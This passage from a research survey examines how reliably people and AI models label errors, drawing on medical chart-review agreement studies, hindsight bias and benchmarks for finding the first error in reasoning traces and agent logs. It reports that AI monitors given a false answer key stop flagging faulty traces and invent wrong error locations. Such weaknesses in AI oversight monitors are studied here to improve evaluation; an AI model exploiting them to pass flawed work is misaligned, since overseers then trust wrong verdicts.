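An author who makes a natural mistake usually believes it, so the rest of the text tends to fit the mistake. A planted error goes into text written to fit the correct version, so later passages may contradict it, and a reader can sometimes notice the contradiction without understanding the subject. Xi and colleagues tried to prevent this by letting the model change several passages at once, and their annotators found no superficial inconsistencies.

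A planted error can also be harder to find than a natural one. The filter in *FLAWS* removed the errors that a model could find, leaving 39% of those planted by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 7% of those planted by GPT 5. This difference affected the scores of another model, DeepSeek Reasoner, which located 39.3% of the remaining Gemini errors and 28.3% of the remaining GPT 5 errors. These scores depend as much on how the researchers chose the errors as on the model's ability, and the same would be true of a human detection rate.

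Basili and Selby's results suggest that whether a fault was planted or accidental may matter less than the text around it. The original programmers had made all the faults in the list and database programs by accident, yet these two programs had the highest and lowest detection rates among the professionals. The text formatter, which had both planted and accidental faults, fell in between. Three programs are too few to settle the question.

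Planted-error studies can also undercount correct answers, because a paper that has passed peer review may still contain errors of its own, and a reader who reports one gets no credit if the researchers score only the planted ones. Xi and colleagues chose accepted papers partly to make this less common. The problem is worse when readers must name the first error, because one unnoticed natural error before the planted one makes the official answer wrong. Researchers can rule this out for some mathematics by starting from computer-checked proofs, but they have no comparable check for most science.

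Readers also behave differently when they know a text contains an error. Every paper in *FLAWS* has a planted error, and a model can name ten passages without penalty for wrong ones. An annotator of AI reasoning has to be willing to answer "no error". An experiment meant to predict how well annotators do this job would need to include error-free texts and count objections to sound steps as well as missed errors.

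Experiments can also use natural faults. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* tested whether reviewers of 119 medical trial reports had noticed missing information on nine points. The usual reviewers were right on an average of 5.03 points, and early-career reviewers with a short training course and an online checklist were right on 6.39. Tossing a coin for each point would give an average of 4.5. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the usual reviewers, who were not filling in a checklist and may have noticed problems without mentioning them. These faults were more realistic than planted ones, but the researchers had to rely on two other reviewers to decide which reports were at fault.

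## Repeated review of medical records

In a chart review, clinicians read a patient's record after treatment and judge whether the care caused harm, whether it involved an error, and whether better care would have prevented the harm. Hospitals use these reviews to monitor safety, and researchers use them to estimate how many patients medical care injures. Researchers have often had different physicians review the same records, so medicine has unusually good data on how far experts agree about failures that nobody planted.

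### What a reviewer has to decide

*Incidence of Adverse Events and Negligence in Hospitalized Patients* (Brennan, Leape and colleagues, 1991) reported the first results of the Harvard Medical Practice Study, which covered about 30,000 hospital stays in New York State. The study defined an adverse event as an injury caused by medical care rather than by the disease, and that prolonged the hospital stay or left the patient disabled at discharge. It defined negligence as care below the standard expected of physicians in their community. For example, a stroke during a justified and properly performed examination of the heart's arteries was an adverse event but did not involve negligence.

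In another of their cases, a man had rectal bleeding. The physician examined only part of the bowel, found nothing, and reassured him when the bleeding continued. Twenty-two months later the patient had colon cancer that had spread to the liver. The reviewers blamed substandard care, because a proper investigation might have found the cancer while it was still curable.

This is much like looking for the decisive error in an agent's log. The reviewer reads a long record, already knows how it ended, and has to judge what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Reviewers can also disagree about where the error occurred. One might blame the incomplete examination, while another might consider it a reasonable start and blame the decision to stop there.

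Reviewers of a medical record have an incomplete account of the care, whereas annotators of a written proof have the whole argument. A physician may have asked the right question without writing down the answer. For *Epidemiology of diagnostic errors in pediatric emergency departments using electronic triggers*, researchers planned to record detailed causes of each missed diagnosis, but reviewers could not find the information consistently enough to go beyond broad categories such as "patient" or "provider".

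Medicine also has no formal standard of correctness. In the coat problem, 120 divided by 0.8 is 150 no matter who checks it, but whether a physician should have ordered another test depends on what other competent physicians would have done, and they may disagree.

### Agreement on harm and on fault

In the Harvard study, nurses and records analysts screened the records, and two physicians independently reviewed each flagged record. To test reliability, a second team reviewed all 318 flagged records from two hospitals. The table compares the two teams' verdicts.

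| Verdict | Both teams | Only one team | Neither team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse event | 35 | 34 | 249 |
| Negligence | 4 | 21 | 293 |

The teams agreed on whether an adverse event had occurred in 89% of records, and on whether there had been negligence in 93%. But negligence was rare, which makes agreement by chance more likely. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.61 for adverse events and 0.24 for negligence. When one team found negligence, the other also found it only about 28% of the time.

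Brennan and colleagues averaged the confidence scores of the physicians who reviewed each record, which evens out some of the differences between individuals. Localio and colleagues compared individual physicians' judgments in *Identifying adverse events caused by medical care* (1996), using 7,533 pairs of reviews by 127 physicians. Both physicians found an adverse event in 757 cases, but in 971 they gave extremely different judgments about whether one had occurred.

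Much of this disagreement came from different thresholds. Even after statistical adjustment, individual physicians reported at least slight evidence of an adverse event in 9.9% to 43.7% of cases. Agreement tended to improve with experience. It was highest on wound infections, which leave visible signs, and lowest on failures to diagnose or treat. These failures are omissions, which are also hard for annotators of proofs, because they have to decide when the missing action became necessary.

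Later studies also found that physicians agree less about fault than about harm. Thomas and colleagues (2002) used three independent reviews of 500 records from Utah and Colorado. In *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible* (Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues, 2018), reviewers re-examined the records of 50 patients who had died. The Amsterdam study *Trauma-related preventable death* asked five outside experts from different specialties to assess 36 deaths from severe injuries.

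| Source | Kappa for harm | Kappa for fault or preventability |
|---|---|---|
| Brennan and colleagues | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Thomas and colleagues | 0.40 to 0.41 | 0.19 to 0.23 |
| Klein and colleagues | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| *Trauma-related preventable death* | 0.47 (could the patient have survived?) | 0.30 |

The rarity of negligence explains some of this gap, but probably not all of it. In the study by Klein and colleagues, kappa for preventability was 0.64 when reviewers rated the same record twice, but only 0.03 when a different reviewer rated it. If rarity were the main problem, both figures should have been low. The sample was small, but the result suggests that each reviewer had a fairly stable idea of what was preventable and that these ideas differed between reviewers.

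### How the counting rule changes the result

Researchers have to decide how many reviewers must find an error before it counts. In the Harvard reliability test, 25 cases counted as negligence if a finding by either team was enough, but only four did if both teams had to find it. Studies also differ in how certain a reviewer must be. According to *The incidence and nature of in-hospital adverse events*, a literature review, four studies required a score of at least 4 on a six-point scale before counting care as the cause of an injury, while two accepted a score of 2.

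Thomas and colleagues examined how such rules affect national estimates. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body, had published a widely quoted estimate of up to 98,000 deaths a year from medical error. According to California Healthline's *New Study Questions Results of 1999 Institute of Medicine Report*, Thomas and colleagues found a range from 50% fewer deaths to 30% more. They counted fewer errors when they used three reviewers instead of one and required high confidence.

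Hayward and Hofer (2001) had physicians review 111 deaths at seven US veterans' hospitals, many of them more than once. KFF Health News' *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes* summarizes the results. The physicians judged that optimal care might have prevented 22.7% of the deaths and rated 6% as probably or definitely preventable, much as in earlier studies. But when one reviewer blamed an error for a death, most of the other reviewers of that death disagreed.

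Suppose four physicians estimate the chance that better care would have saved a patient at 80%, 10%, 5% and 5%. A researcher who commissions only one review has a one in four chance of counting this death as preventable, while a researcher who averages all four gets 25% and does not count it.

After adjusting for the variation between reviewers, Hayward and Hofer estimated that 0.5% of the patients who died would have lived another three months in good mental condition with optimal care. Part of the drop from the 6% figure arises because this estimate measures something different, since a death can be preventable even if the patient would have died of something else within three months.

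A member of the Harvard team criticized the study in the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (2001). By the time of the study, the high death estimates were famous and many physicians resented them, so some reviewers may have unconsciously wanted to find fewer errors. Averaging would not remove a bias that most reviewers shared. Averaging also treats the physician who answered 80% as mistaken, when that physician may have been the only one to notice the error.

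However, single reviews of rare events can be unreliable because even a low false-positive rate can produce more false cases than real ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 deaths were preventable, and a reviewer recognizes 60% of those but also wrongly blames an error for 5% of the others. The reviewer would report 30 real cases and about 48 false ones. That total is over 50% higher than the true number, and most of the reported cases are false.

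In a simulation, Hayward, Heisler and colleagues (2007) found that a majority vote of three reviewers can still overestimate preventable deaths by 50% to 100%, compared with the rate that 50 reviewers per case would give. This weakens Brennan and colleagues' argument that the similar totals from their two teams suggested the overall rates were accurate. Two teams with similar rates of false findings would also report similar totals.

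The number of reviewers needed for a reliable verdict on one record can be large. *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals* puts the reliability of a single judgment of preventability between 0.22 and 0.27, whether reviewers chose from five categories or gave a percentage. (Reliability here is the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between records.) If one reviewer has a reliability of r, the average of k independent reviewers has a reliability of

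R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.25, it takes 12 reviewers to reach a reliability of 0.8. This formula doesn't always match published results. *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital*, in which four physicians rated each of 480 deaths, reports a reliability of 0.14 for one reviewer and 0.68 for the average of four. The formula gives 0.39 for four, so the researchers may have calculated the two published figures differently.

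### Discussion between reviewers

Most projects use two reviewers rather than 12 and ask them to discuss their disagreements. Discussion reliably makes the two agree. In *A framework to assess patient-reported adverse outcomes arising during hospitalization*, the kappas for three pairs of reviewers rose from 0.14–0.33 to 0.62–0.76 after the reviewers reconsidered the cases they had disagreed on. In *Prevalence of Adverse Events in Mexico*, agreement on 35 records rose from 85.7% to 100%.

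Researchers can learn whether the agreed verdicts are any better only by comparing them with the verdicts of people who did not take part in the discussion. In an experiment that made this comparison, 13 physicians made 741 reviews of 95 records. All the patients had suffered serious events related to abnormal laboratory results, such as kidney failure or very low potassium. The physicians rated how far medical care had caused the event, discussed their differences in pairs, and then rated the record again.

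The reliability of these ratings rose from 0.46 to 0.71 between the two members of a pair, but only from 0.36 to 0.40 between members of different pairs. For overall quality of care, it rose from 0.35 to 0.58 within pairs and from 0.14 to 0.17 across pairs.

For example, suppose a record divides physicians evenly, so that any two agree half the time. If two physicians discuss it until one persuades the other, they will always end up agreeing. But if the more persuasive one is equally likely to hold either view, two such pairs will still reach the same conclusion only half the time.

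The reliability figures show how large this effect was. Treat each rating as the sum of three parts, one that reflects differences between records that all physicians recognize, one that the two members of a pair share with each other but not with other pairs, and one that is individual. Reliability across pairs is the share of variation due to the first part, and reliability within pairs is the share due to the first two together. For the ratings of whether care caused the event, this gives:

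| Source of variation | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between records that all physicians recognize | 36% | 40% |
| Opinions shared only within a pair | 10% | 31% |
| Individual opinions | 54% | 29% |

Discussion reduced the share of variation due to individual physicians by 25 percentage points, but increased the share due to opinions particular to each pair by 21 points. On the same assumptions, the average rating of a pair after discussion has a reliability of 0.47, compared with 0.53 for the average rating of two physicians from different pairs before discussion. Researchers would therefore have obtained slightly more reliable ratings by averaging two separate opinions.

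The physicians in each pair also shared some opinions before they discussed a record. Physicians who regularly work together probably learn what their partner counts as an error and come to apply the same unwritten rules.

Zegers, de Bruijne and colleagues (2009), in *The inter-rater agreement of retrospective assessments of adverse events does not improve*, found the same pattern in Dutch hospitals. Two physicians reviewed each record independently, then settled any disagreement by discussion. Kappa within pairs was 0.64 on 4,272 records, but kappa between pairs was 0.25 on the 119 records that a second pair also reviewed. The 95% confidence interval for the second figure is wide, from 0.05 to 0.45, but even its upper end is well below 0.64. Zegers and colleagues concluded that two reviewers and a consensus procedure were no more reliable than one reviewer.

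A team can agree with its own earlier verdicts without agreeing with another team's. *Adverse Drug Events in Older Hospitalized Patients* reports that a team reviewed 25 patients' records again after a year. Its kappa was 0.74 with its own earlier verdicts and 0.24 with another team's. In Belgium, two teams reviewed the same 1,515 records from eight hospitals. One team rated care as a highly probable cause of 95.5% of the adverse events, and the other gave that rating to 38.9%.

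Discussion may still be useful, since the small gains across pairs may come from corrected oversights. But a kappa from two annotators who trained together, or who have settled many earlier disputes, is likely to overstate how well they would agree with a stranger.

### Explicit criteria

Hospitals can also replace overall judgments with specific criteria. For *Validating adverse events in administrative healthcare data in Ireland*, researchers searched records for only four kinds of event: delirium, pneumonia, pressure ulcers and urinary infections. A third researcher reviewed 100 records without seeing the first verdicts. Agreement was 90% (kappa 0.74) on whether a record contained any such event and 97% (kappa 0.79) on the specific event.

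These are among the best figures in the field, but the researchers asked a narrower question. A reviewer can find a pressure ulcer in the record without deciding whether a nurse should have prevented it. When other researchers compared explicit criteria with physicians' overall judgments of quality, kappa was 0.13 for medical patients and 0.00 for surgical ones. The physicians often dismissed the problems the criteria had identified, calling them unavoidable or minor lapses in otherwise satisfactory care. Criteria can therefore make reviewers consistent while moving them away from physicians' judgments.

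Many recent studies of diagnostic error use a compromise called the Revised Safer Dx Instrument. As *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* explains, reviewers first consider 12 statements about the diagnostic process. They use their answers to form an overall impression, without adding them up, and then rate a 13th statement that decides whether there was an error. Reviewers therefore all consider the same aspects of the process, but each decides how serious a problem must be to count as an error.

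Marx, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, had two experienced internists apply it to the records of 347 patients at five Swiss hospitals. The internists agreed on 86.2% of patients and disagreed on the other 48. Both found an error in only 18. Kappa was 0.43, while Gwet's AC1, a measure that stays high when nearly all verdicts are the same, was 0.84.

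After discussion with senior colleagues, 32 of the 48 cases on which the two internists had disagreed were counted as errors. These made up about 64% of the errors in the final count. (The published counts add up to 50 patients with an error, though the stated total is 52.) In the 32 cases, one internist may have overlooked something, or the reviewer who could point to a specific lapse may have had an advantage in the argument. A second panel might have settled some of the disputes differently.

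Marx and colleagues also recorded the factors that contributed to each error, 6.7 on average. One patient arrived with fever, a fast pulse and a red, swollen leg with blood-filled blisters. Physicians diagnosed a skin infection, and when the patient got worse overnight, they suspected a blood clot in the lungs. The patient actually had a rapidly spreading infection that destroys tissue, and needed emergency surgery the next morning. The reviewers listed a misinterpreted examination finding, too much weight on another diagnosis, a failure to consider the right one and a failure to recognize the urgency. If they had been limited to one "first error", they could reasonably have picked different ones.

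In *Screening for Missed Opportunities for Diagnosis in the ED* (Marks, Gibney and colleagues, 2026), two of five emergency physicians reviewed each of 288 cases in which a patient had come back or deteriorated. The two reviewers agreed on 81.9% of cases and disagreed on about 52, which is more than the 39 missed diagnoses in the final count.

Marks and colleagues also compared six AI models with the physicians. GPT-5 mini agreed with individual physicians almost as well as the physicians agreed with one another (AC1 of 0.75 and 0.78, respectively), but it found only 10 of the 39 missed diagnoses. Claude Sonnet 4 found 28 but raised many false alarms, and its AC1 was 0.31. Because errors were rare, a model could match the physicians fairly closely by reporting few errors.

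### Knowing how the case ended

A reviewer who knows that a patient died may judge the same decision more harshly than if the patient had recovered. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, tested this with 21 cases of complications from anesthesia. They wrote a second version of each case that kept the care the same but changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, or vice versa. The 112 anesthesiologists who judged the care were about 30% more likely to call it substandard when the injury was permanent.

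Newer experiments have found similar effects. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 Dutch supervisors graded trainee doctors' diagnostic decisions in six short cases with ambiguous diagnoses. Each case had two versions that differed only in the last sentence, which gave the patient's outcome. The average grade was 6.26 out of 10 when the patient did well and 5.25 when the patient did not. A grade of 5 or below meant insufficient performance.

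A bad outcome may affect reviewers' ratings less when the quality of care is clear. In *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, 191 clinicians rated the care lower after a bad outcome in three of four cases. The exception was the case the researchers had written to show excellent care. One case isn't much evidence, but the outcome would plausibly matter most when the reviewer is in doubt.

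*Is bias in the eye of the beholder?* (Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues, 2017) comes closest to the problem of locating an error in reasoning. In this study, 37 physicians judged which cognitive biases, such as settling on a diagnosis too early, were present in descriptions of diagnostic work. The physicians could not agree on individual biases, and they identified twice as many when the outcome implied that the diagnosis was wrong.

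Annotators of AI reasoning often know that the final answer is wrong, which is stronger evidence of an error than a bad outcome is for a physician reviewing a medical record. A patient can have a stroke despite perfect care, but correct reasoning about a well-posed problem cannot lead to a wrong answer. An annotator with a reliable answer key can therefore conclude that the trace contains an error, but this knowledge may make ordinary steps seem suspicious.

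This could move labels toward the start of the trace. In the earlier example of a trace whose only error is in step 10, an annotator who wrongly rejects 3% of sound steps stops too early 24% of the time. If knowing that the answer is wrong makes each mistaken rejection 30% more likely, the annotator stops too early 30% of the time. That 30% increase comes from the anesthesiologists, and nobody has shown that it applies to annotators, who may be less affected when they can check a step by calculation. The outcome has more room to influence their verdict when the possible error is a missing justification. If the answer is right, annotators might instead excuse a gap that they would otherwise have marked.

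Telling annotators to ignore the answer may not help much. In experiments by Baron and Hershey (1988), participants rated decisions as better thought out when the outcome was good, even though the participants had all the information the decision maker had. Those who said outcomes should not count still let them affect their ratings.

PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, publishes advice to hide the outcome from reviewers who classify diagnostic mistakes. Researchers can do this for many reasoning traces by withholding the answer key and the last step until the annotator has labelled the rest, much as Chu and colleagues did for their question-answering traces. The annotator then loses a warning that an error exists, so some errors will go unnoticed. Researchers can't hide the outcome when the task is to find the decisive error in an agent's log, because the annotator has to explain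 a known failure.

Caplan and colleagues' experiment would be easy to adapt to reasoning traces. Researchers could remove the last step, tell half the annotators that the answer was right and the other half that it was wrong, and compare the steps each group marked.

### When a disagreement matters

Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records*, recorded how much each disagreement between reviewers mattered, which most studies leave out. They did not ask the reviewers to find errors. Multiple myeloma is a blood cancer that physicians often treat for many years, and the study's patients, at a German hospital, had a median of 55 documents each. Four oncologists answered questions about 100 patients, with two independently answering each of 500 questions. A senior specialist in blood diseases settled the disagreements.

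The oncologists gave matching answers to 65.2% of the questions. Kappa was 0.69 for questions answerable from a single record, 0.60 for questions that required following events over time, and 0.57 for those that required applying medical criteria to several kinds of document.

The researchers kept another 143 questions after adjudication. In 39.2% of these, the two answers were interchangeable or equivalent, and in 36.4% the difference had no clinical significance. Only 12 questions (8.4%) involved a clinically significant disagreement. The raw agreement of 65.2% therefore understates the oncologists' reliability for practical purposes.

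The 8.4% does not count the 31 excluded questions. If all of those had involved clinically significant disagreements, which is unlikely, the share would be about 25%. The figure also depends on one specialist, who drafted the questions and, as the only adjudicator, decided which disagreements were significant.

In one run, an AI system's answers differed from the adjudicated labels on 115 questions. The specialist reviewed these differences and judged that the label was wrong and the system right on 11 questions. Both answers were defensible on another 39. At least 2.3% of the 469 labels were therefore wrong by the specialist's own later judgment, even after two independent reviews and adjudication. The specialist reviewed only the differences, and so would have missed any label that was wrong in the same way as the system's answer.

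The AI system made errors on 57 questions, while the oncologists disagreed on 64, not counting equivalent answers. But 33 of the system's errors were clinically significant, compared with 12 of the oncologists' disagreements. Moll and colleagues note that the comparison is uneven because they measured the system against the final labels and the oncologists against each other before adjudication. Classifying disagreements about first errors by significance in a similar way would help separate trivial ones from serious ones.

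## What the labels can support when used to oversee AI

Researchers use first-error labels to score AI checkers, to train them, and to audit single traces, for instance to find which part of an agent system to repair. Annotators' mistakes affect each use differently, and a simple model gives a rough idea of how much.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Suppose every faulty trace has one true first error, and each annotator names it with probability q, independently of the others. Suppose too that annotators who go wrong rarely choose the same wrong step. Two annotators then agree almost only when both are right, so

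exact agreement ≈ q²

In Yeadon and colleagues' physics pilot, exact agreement was 0.434, so q is about 0.66. In LongRCA Bench, exact agreement was 0.403, so q is about 0.63.

If one such annotator supplied all the labels, a perfect checker would score about 66%, because it would be marked wrong wherever the annotator had made a mistake.

With three annotators, the chance that at least two name the true step is

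q³ + 3q²(1 − q) ≈ 0.73

A majority vote of three annotators is therefore right only about 7 percentage points more often than a single annotator. In most of the other cases, the three annotators name three different steps, so the researchers at least learn that the label is doubtful.

Auditing a single trace requires more certainty than comparing checkers over hundreds of traces. A single label is wrong about one time in three, which is too often to justify rebuilding a component or blaming its designer. Under this model, two matching labels would almost certainly be right, but two labels would match on only 43% of traces.

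### When annotators make the same mistakes

The model assumes that wrong choices scatter and that all traces are equally hard. The table shows what happens if either assumption fails. All three rows match the observed agreement of 0.434.

| Assumption | One annotator is right | At least two of three name the true step | Two matching labels are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong choices never coincide | 66% | 73% | 100% |
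| Two annotators who are both wrong choose the same step half the time | 59% | 64% | 81% |
| Half the traces are easy (90% right) and half are hard (24% right) | 57% | 56% | 100% |

The third row is probably more realistic than the first, because the ProcessBench annotators disagreed far more on some solutions than on others. In that row, a majority vote is no better than one annotator, because two out of three people seldom find an error that each finds only 24% of the time.

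Shared blind spots can inflate the accuracy estimate more than the second row suggests. Suppose that 60 of 100 traces have an obvious error that every annotator finds. In each of the other 40, each annotator picks the correct step 30% of the time and otherwise picks the same valid but odd-looking step. The annotators would agree on 83% of the traces. The q² model would give an accuracy of 91%, but their actual accuracy would be 72%.

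A perfect checker would agree with one of these annotators on 72% of the traces, while a checker that always chose the odd-looking step would agree on 88%. The benchmark would rank the worse checker first, and adding more annotators of the same kind would not change the order.

The model also fails when the rule is ambiguous. In the invented trace about n² + 45, an annotator who counts missing justifications stops at step 2, and one who counts only false claims stops at step 4. If half the annotators follow each reading and nobody makes a mistake, two chosen at random will agree half the time. The model would then give an accuracy of 71%, although no single step is the true answer. Adding annotators wouldn't settle the label, because even a hundred would split about evenly. Only a clearer rule would.

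### Rankings are more robust than scores

If a checker names the true first error with probability p, an annotator does so with probability q, and their mistakes are unrelated, the checker's expected score against that annotator's labels is about pq. With q at 0.66, checkers that are right 60% and 50% of the time would score 40% and 33%. The better checker still scores higher, but both scores are far too low, and the gap shrinks from 10 points to less than 7. Detecting the smaller gap would take about 2.3 times as many traces.

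Zhang and colleagues tested how much results on LongRCA Bench depend on whose labels are used. They used the 294 agent runs with more than one human label and six automatic methods, all running on the same language model. They randomly picked one human label for each run, scored each method's predictions against those labels, and repeated this 10,000 times. The table gives the results for the best method, which was their own.

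| | Exact step | Within five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Score against the final labels | 21.8% | 35.4% |
| Average score against random picks | 23.5% | 36.2% |
| Middle 95% of those scores | 21.1% to 25.9% | 33.7% to 38.8% |
| Draws in which it came first | 100% | 99.68% |
| Draws that kept the order of all six methods | 98.39% | 72.15% |

The top method's lead therefore doesn't depend on which annotator read which run, even though two annotators chose the same step only 40% of the time. It beat the next best method by about 3 to 9 percentage points at identifying the exact step.

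This is good evidence for the ranking, but it covers only disagreements that the annotators had. If most of them missed the same kind of error, every draw would contain that mistake. Zhang and colleagues say that the test does not estimate how accurate the labels are. They also held the predictions fixed, although the top method's output varies a lot from trial to trial. In three trials on the same 30 runs, it found the labelled step in 26.7%, 30.0% and 43.3% of the runs, and any two trials gave the same answer for only 50% to 57% of the runs.

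The absolute score is much harder to interpret. On all 1,140 runs, the best method found the labelled step 24.1% of the time. Dividing that score by a q of 0.63 would raise the method's estimated accuracy to 38%. But this correction is right only if the method does equally well on the runs that annotators get right and those they get wrong. If it does better on runs that people also find easy, its true accuracy is below 38%. So the method probably finds the decisive error between a quarter and two fifths of the time, and the labels aren't enough to narrow this range much.

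### Keeping only the labels that annotators agree on

Consensus filtering removes many wrong labels, because two annotators who are both wrong often mark different places. But it also removes the hardest traces. In the third row of the earlier table, keeping only the traces on which two annotators match would leave 43% of them, and 93% of those would be easy, although half of the original collection was hard. The remaining labels would be nearly perfect, but a checker's score on them would be weak evidence of how well it handles hard traces. ProcessBench discarded about 30% of its solutions, so it presumably has the same problem in a milder form.

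Yeadon and colleagues asked eight AI models, which they call monitors, to find the first error in their physics solutions. Without a reference answer, the monitors named the labelled step in 26% of the 107 faulty traces. On the 19 traces where the physicist, the AI debate and the final label all gave the same step, they named it 38% of the time. With the reference answer, they named the labelled step in 38% of all the faulty traces and 63% of those 19. The labels on those 19 traces are probably more accurate, and the errors are probably easier to find, but the study can't separate the two effects.

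The filter's strictness should depend on whether accepting a bad proof is worse than rejecting a good one. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) had three inexpensive AI models grade 1,000 olympiad proofs that humans had already graded. When acceptance required a pass from all three models, humans had also passed 85.5% of the accepted proofs, but the models rejected 22% of the proofs that humans had passed. With a majority vote, these figures were 74.4% and 9%. A unanimous rule is therefore better for choosing proofs to trust, though humans had failed about one in seven of the proofs it accepted.

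### Adjudication

An adjudicator can keep hard traces that a filter would discard. Under the q² model with q at 0.66, two annotators are both right 43% of the time, exactly one is right 45% of the time, and both are wrong 12% of the time. An adjudicator who only chooses between two conflicting labels can't help when both are wrong, so the final labels would be at most 88% accurate. If the adjudicator chose correctly in nine out of ten cases where exactly one annotator was right, accuracy would be 84%.

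That is a large improvement on 66%, but it requires an adjudicator who is much more reliable than the annotators. An adjudicator who is no more reliable than the annotators reaches only 73%, the same as adding a third annotator. Adjudicators also usually see only disagreements, so they can't correct a mistake that both annotators made.

The scores from LongRCA Bench give a small reason to doubt that adjudication made the labels more accurate. If it had, a method that often finds the true step should score higher against the final labels than against a random annotator's. All six methods scored slightly lower, on both the exact step and the five-step window. The differences are small and most of the methods are poor, so this isn't strong evidence that adjudication made the labels worse. The two expert adjudicators may have settled on subtle steps that neither the methods nor most annotators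 tend to pick.

### Accepting more than one step

If a dispute comes from an ambiguous rule, researchers can accept every defensible step. Zhang and colleagues mention MP-Bench, a benchmark of agent failures that allows for several plausible steps. In the n² + 45 example, accepting both step 2 and step 4 would give full credit to a checker that follows either reading.

Accepting more than one step as the first error works less well when annotators disagree because of carelessness. If researchers accept the labels of two annotators with a q of 0.66, a perfect checker's score rises from 66% to 88%, but a checker also gets credit for repeating either annotator's mistake. On a ten-step trace with two accepted steps, a random guess is scored as correct 20% of the time instead of 10%. A reasonable compromise would be to accept a second step only if someone can explain which reading of the rule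 supports it.

Near-match scoring accepts any step close to the label, so it needs no such explanation. It works poorly when annotators disagree about which event was the error, because those events can be far apart. It can also make rankings less stable. In LongRCA Bench, the order of all six methods stayed the same in 98% of the draws when scored on the exact step, but in only 72% with a five-step window. Two of the weaker methods were less than a point apart under the looser rule, so a few different labels were enough to swap their order.

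### What a reference answer does to a checker

Annotators and AI checkers can often see the correct final answer. Yeadon and colleagues tested how this affects AI monitors. The monitors read each trace first without the answer, then with an answer that the researchers described as correct. In the instructions, the researchers warned that a solution can reach the right answer through a false step.

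With the answer, balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty traces flagged and the share of clean traces passed, rose from 0.637 to 0.796. But a rule that ignores the reasoning and flags a trace only if its final answer is wrong would score 0.888 on the same data.

Nearly all the gain in finding errors came from traces with a wrong answer, where the share that monitors flagged rose by 0.299. On the 24 traces with a right answer and a false step, the share changed by −0.083 (95% confidence interval −0.196 to 0.030). The study therefore provides no evidence that the answer helped monitors find errors of this second kind, and it may have made monitors worse at finding them. Step labels matter most for these errors, because anyone with an answer key can already tell that a trace with a wrong answer contains an error.

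The researchers then left the reasoning unchanged in 82 traces with a wrong answer, but told seven of the monitors that this answer was correct. The share of traces flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when the monitors were given the true answer, and 39 points lower than when they were given no answer. In 177 cases, a monitor had named exactly the right step before seeing any answer. The monitors passed the trace as free of errors in 98 of these cases when given the false answer, but in only two when given the true one.

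Stronger models were not immune. Claude Fable 5 flagged 83% of these traces without an answer and 19% with the false one.

When the researchers made the opposite change and supplied a wrong answer as the correct one for 50 clean traces, monitors flagged 58 percentage points more of them. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the monitor blamed a step inside the argument rather than the conclusion. A faulty answer key can therefore produce a detailed but wrong label, and the researchers found 16 such keys.

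Yeadon and colleagues did not test whether human annotators have the same weakness. Physicians judge identical care more harshly after a bad outcome, so annotators may also read a step differently when they know the answer is wrong. But a mathematician who has checked a calculation may be harder to sway than a language model, and nobody has measured the difference. The same weakness could also affect the study's own labels, because the people who made them had the reference answers. Some of the 130 traces labelled clean may therefore contain errors, and a monitor that found one would have lost credit for it.

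If annotators label the reasoning before they see the answer, researchers can also report how many labels changed once they saw it, and in which direction. Seeing the answer moved the monitors' flags later in the trace. The share of faulty traces with a flag after the true first error rose from 21% to 35%, perhaps because the monitors worked backward from the conclusion.

### Language models as second annotators

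Expert time is expensive, so researchers increasingly use a language model as one of the annotators. They usually justify this by showing that the model agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other.

In *AlphaDiana*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison on 42 failed attempts by AI systems at reasoning tasks. Two people and the model GPT-5.6 Sol each decided which of 17 kinds of error were present in each attempt, without having to name a step. Kappa was 0.472 between the two people and averaged 0.538 between the model and each person. The confidence intervals overlap, so the model agreed with the people at least roughly as well as the people agreed with each other.

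Each of the 714 decisions was yes or no, so either all three sets of labels agreed or exactly one differed from the other two. The published agreement rates also imply the following split of the decisions.

| Outcome | Decisions |
|---|---|
| All three agreed | 581 |
| Only the first person dissented | 72 |
| Only the model dissented | 39 |
| Only the second person dissented | 22 |

When the two people disagreed, the model's label matched the second person's in 72 of 94 cases, which is why its average agreement is higher than theirs. The second person may have been more accurate, or the model and that person may have applied a similar threshold for how serious a fault must be to count. The errors in the 42 attempts aren't independently known, so the study can't show which explanation is right.

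In the earlier example with the odd-looking step, the annotators agreed with each other 83% of the time, and the checker that always chose that step agreed with each of them 88% of the time. By the usual test it would qualify as a human-level annotator, yet it would be right only 60% of the time, compared with 72% for the annotators. Language models are trained on human writing, so they plausibly accept some of the same false steps that people do.

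A stronger model doesn't necessarily settle disputes either. Grayzel's three models, under the unanimous rule, disagreed with the human grader on 121 of the 1,000 olympiad proofs. Grayzel had a stronger model, GPT-5.5, regrade 40 of these proofs without seeing either verdict. Its grades matched the human's on 22 and the three models' on 18, a split close enough that chance alone would often produce it.

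Its explanations usually concerned a specific question of standards, such as whether a student may cite a classical theorem without proving it. People disagree about such questions too, so another opinion from a model doesn't show which side is right. The grading scale also caused some of the disagreement. The three models could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7 points, and in 32 of the 45 cases where they passed a proof that the human failed, the human had given 4 or 5.

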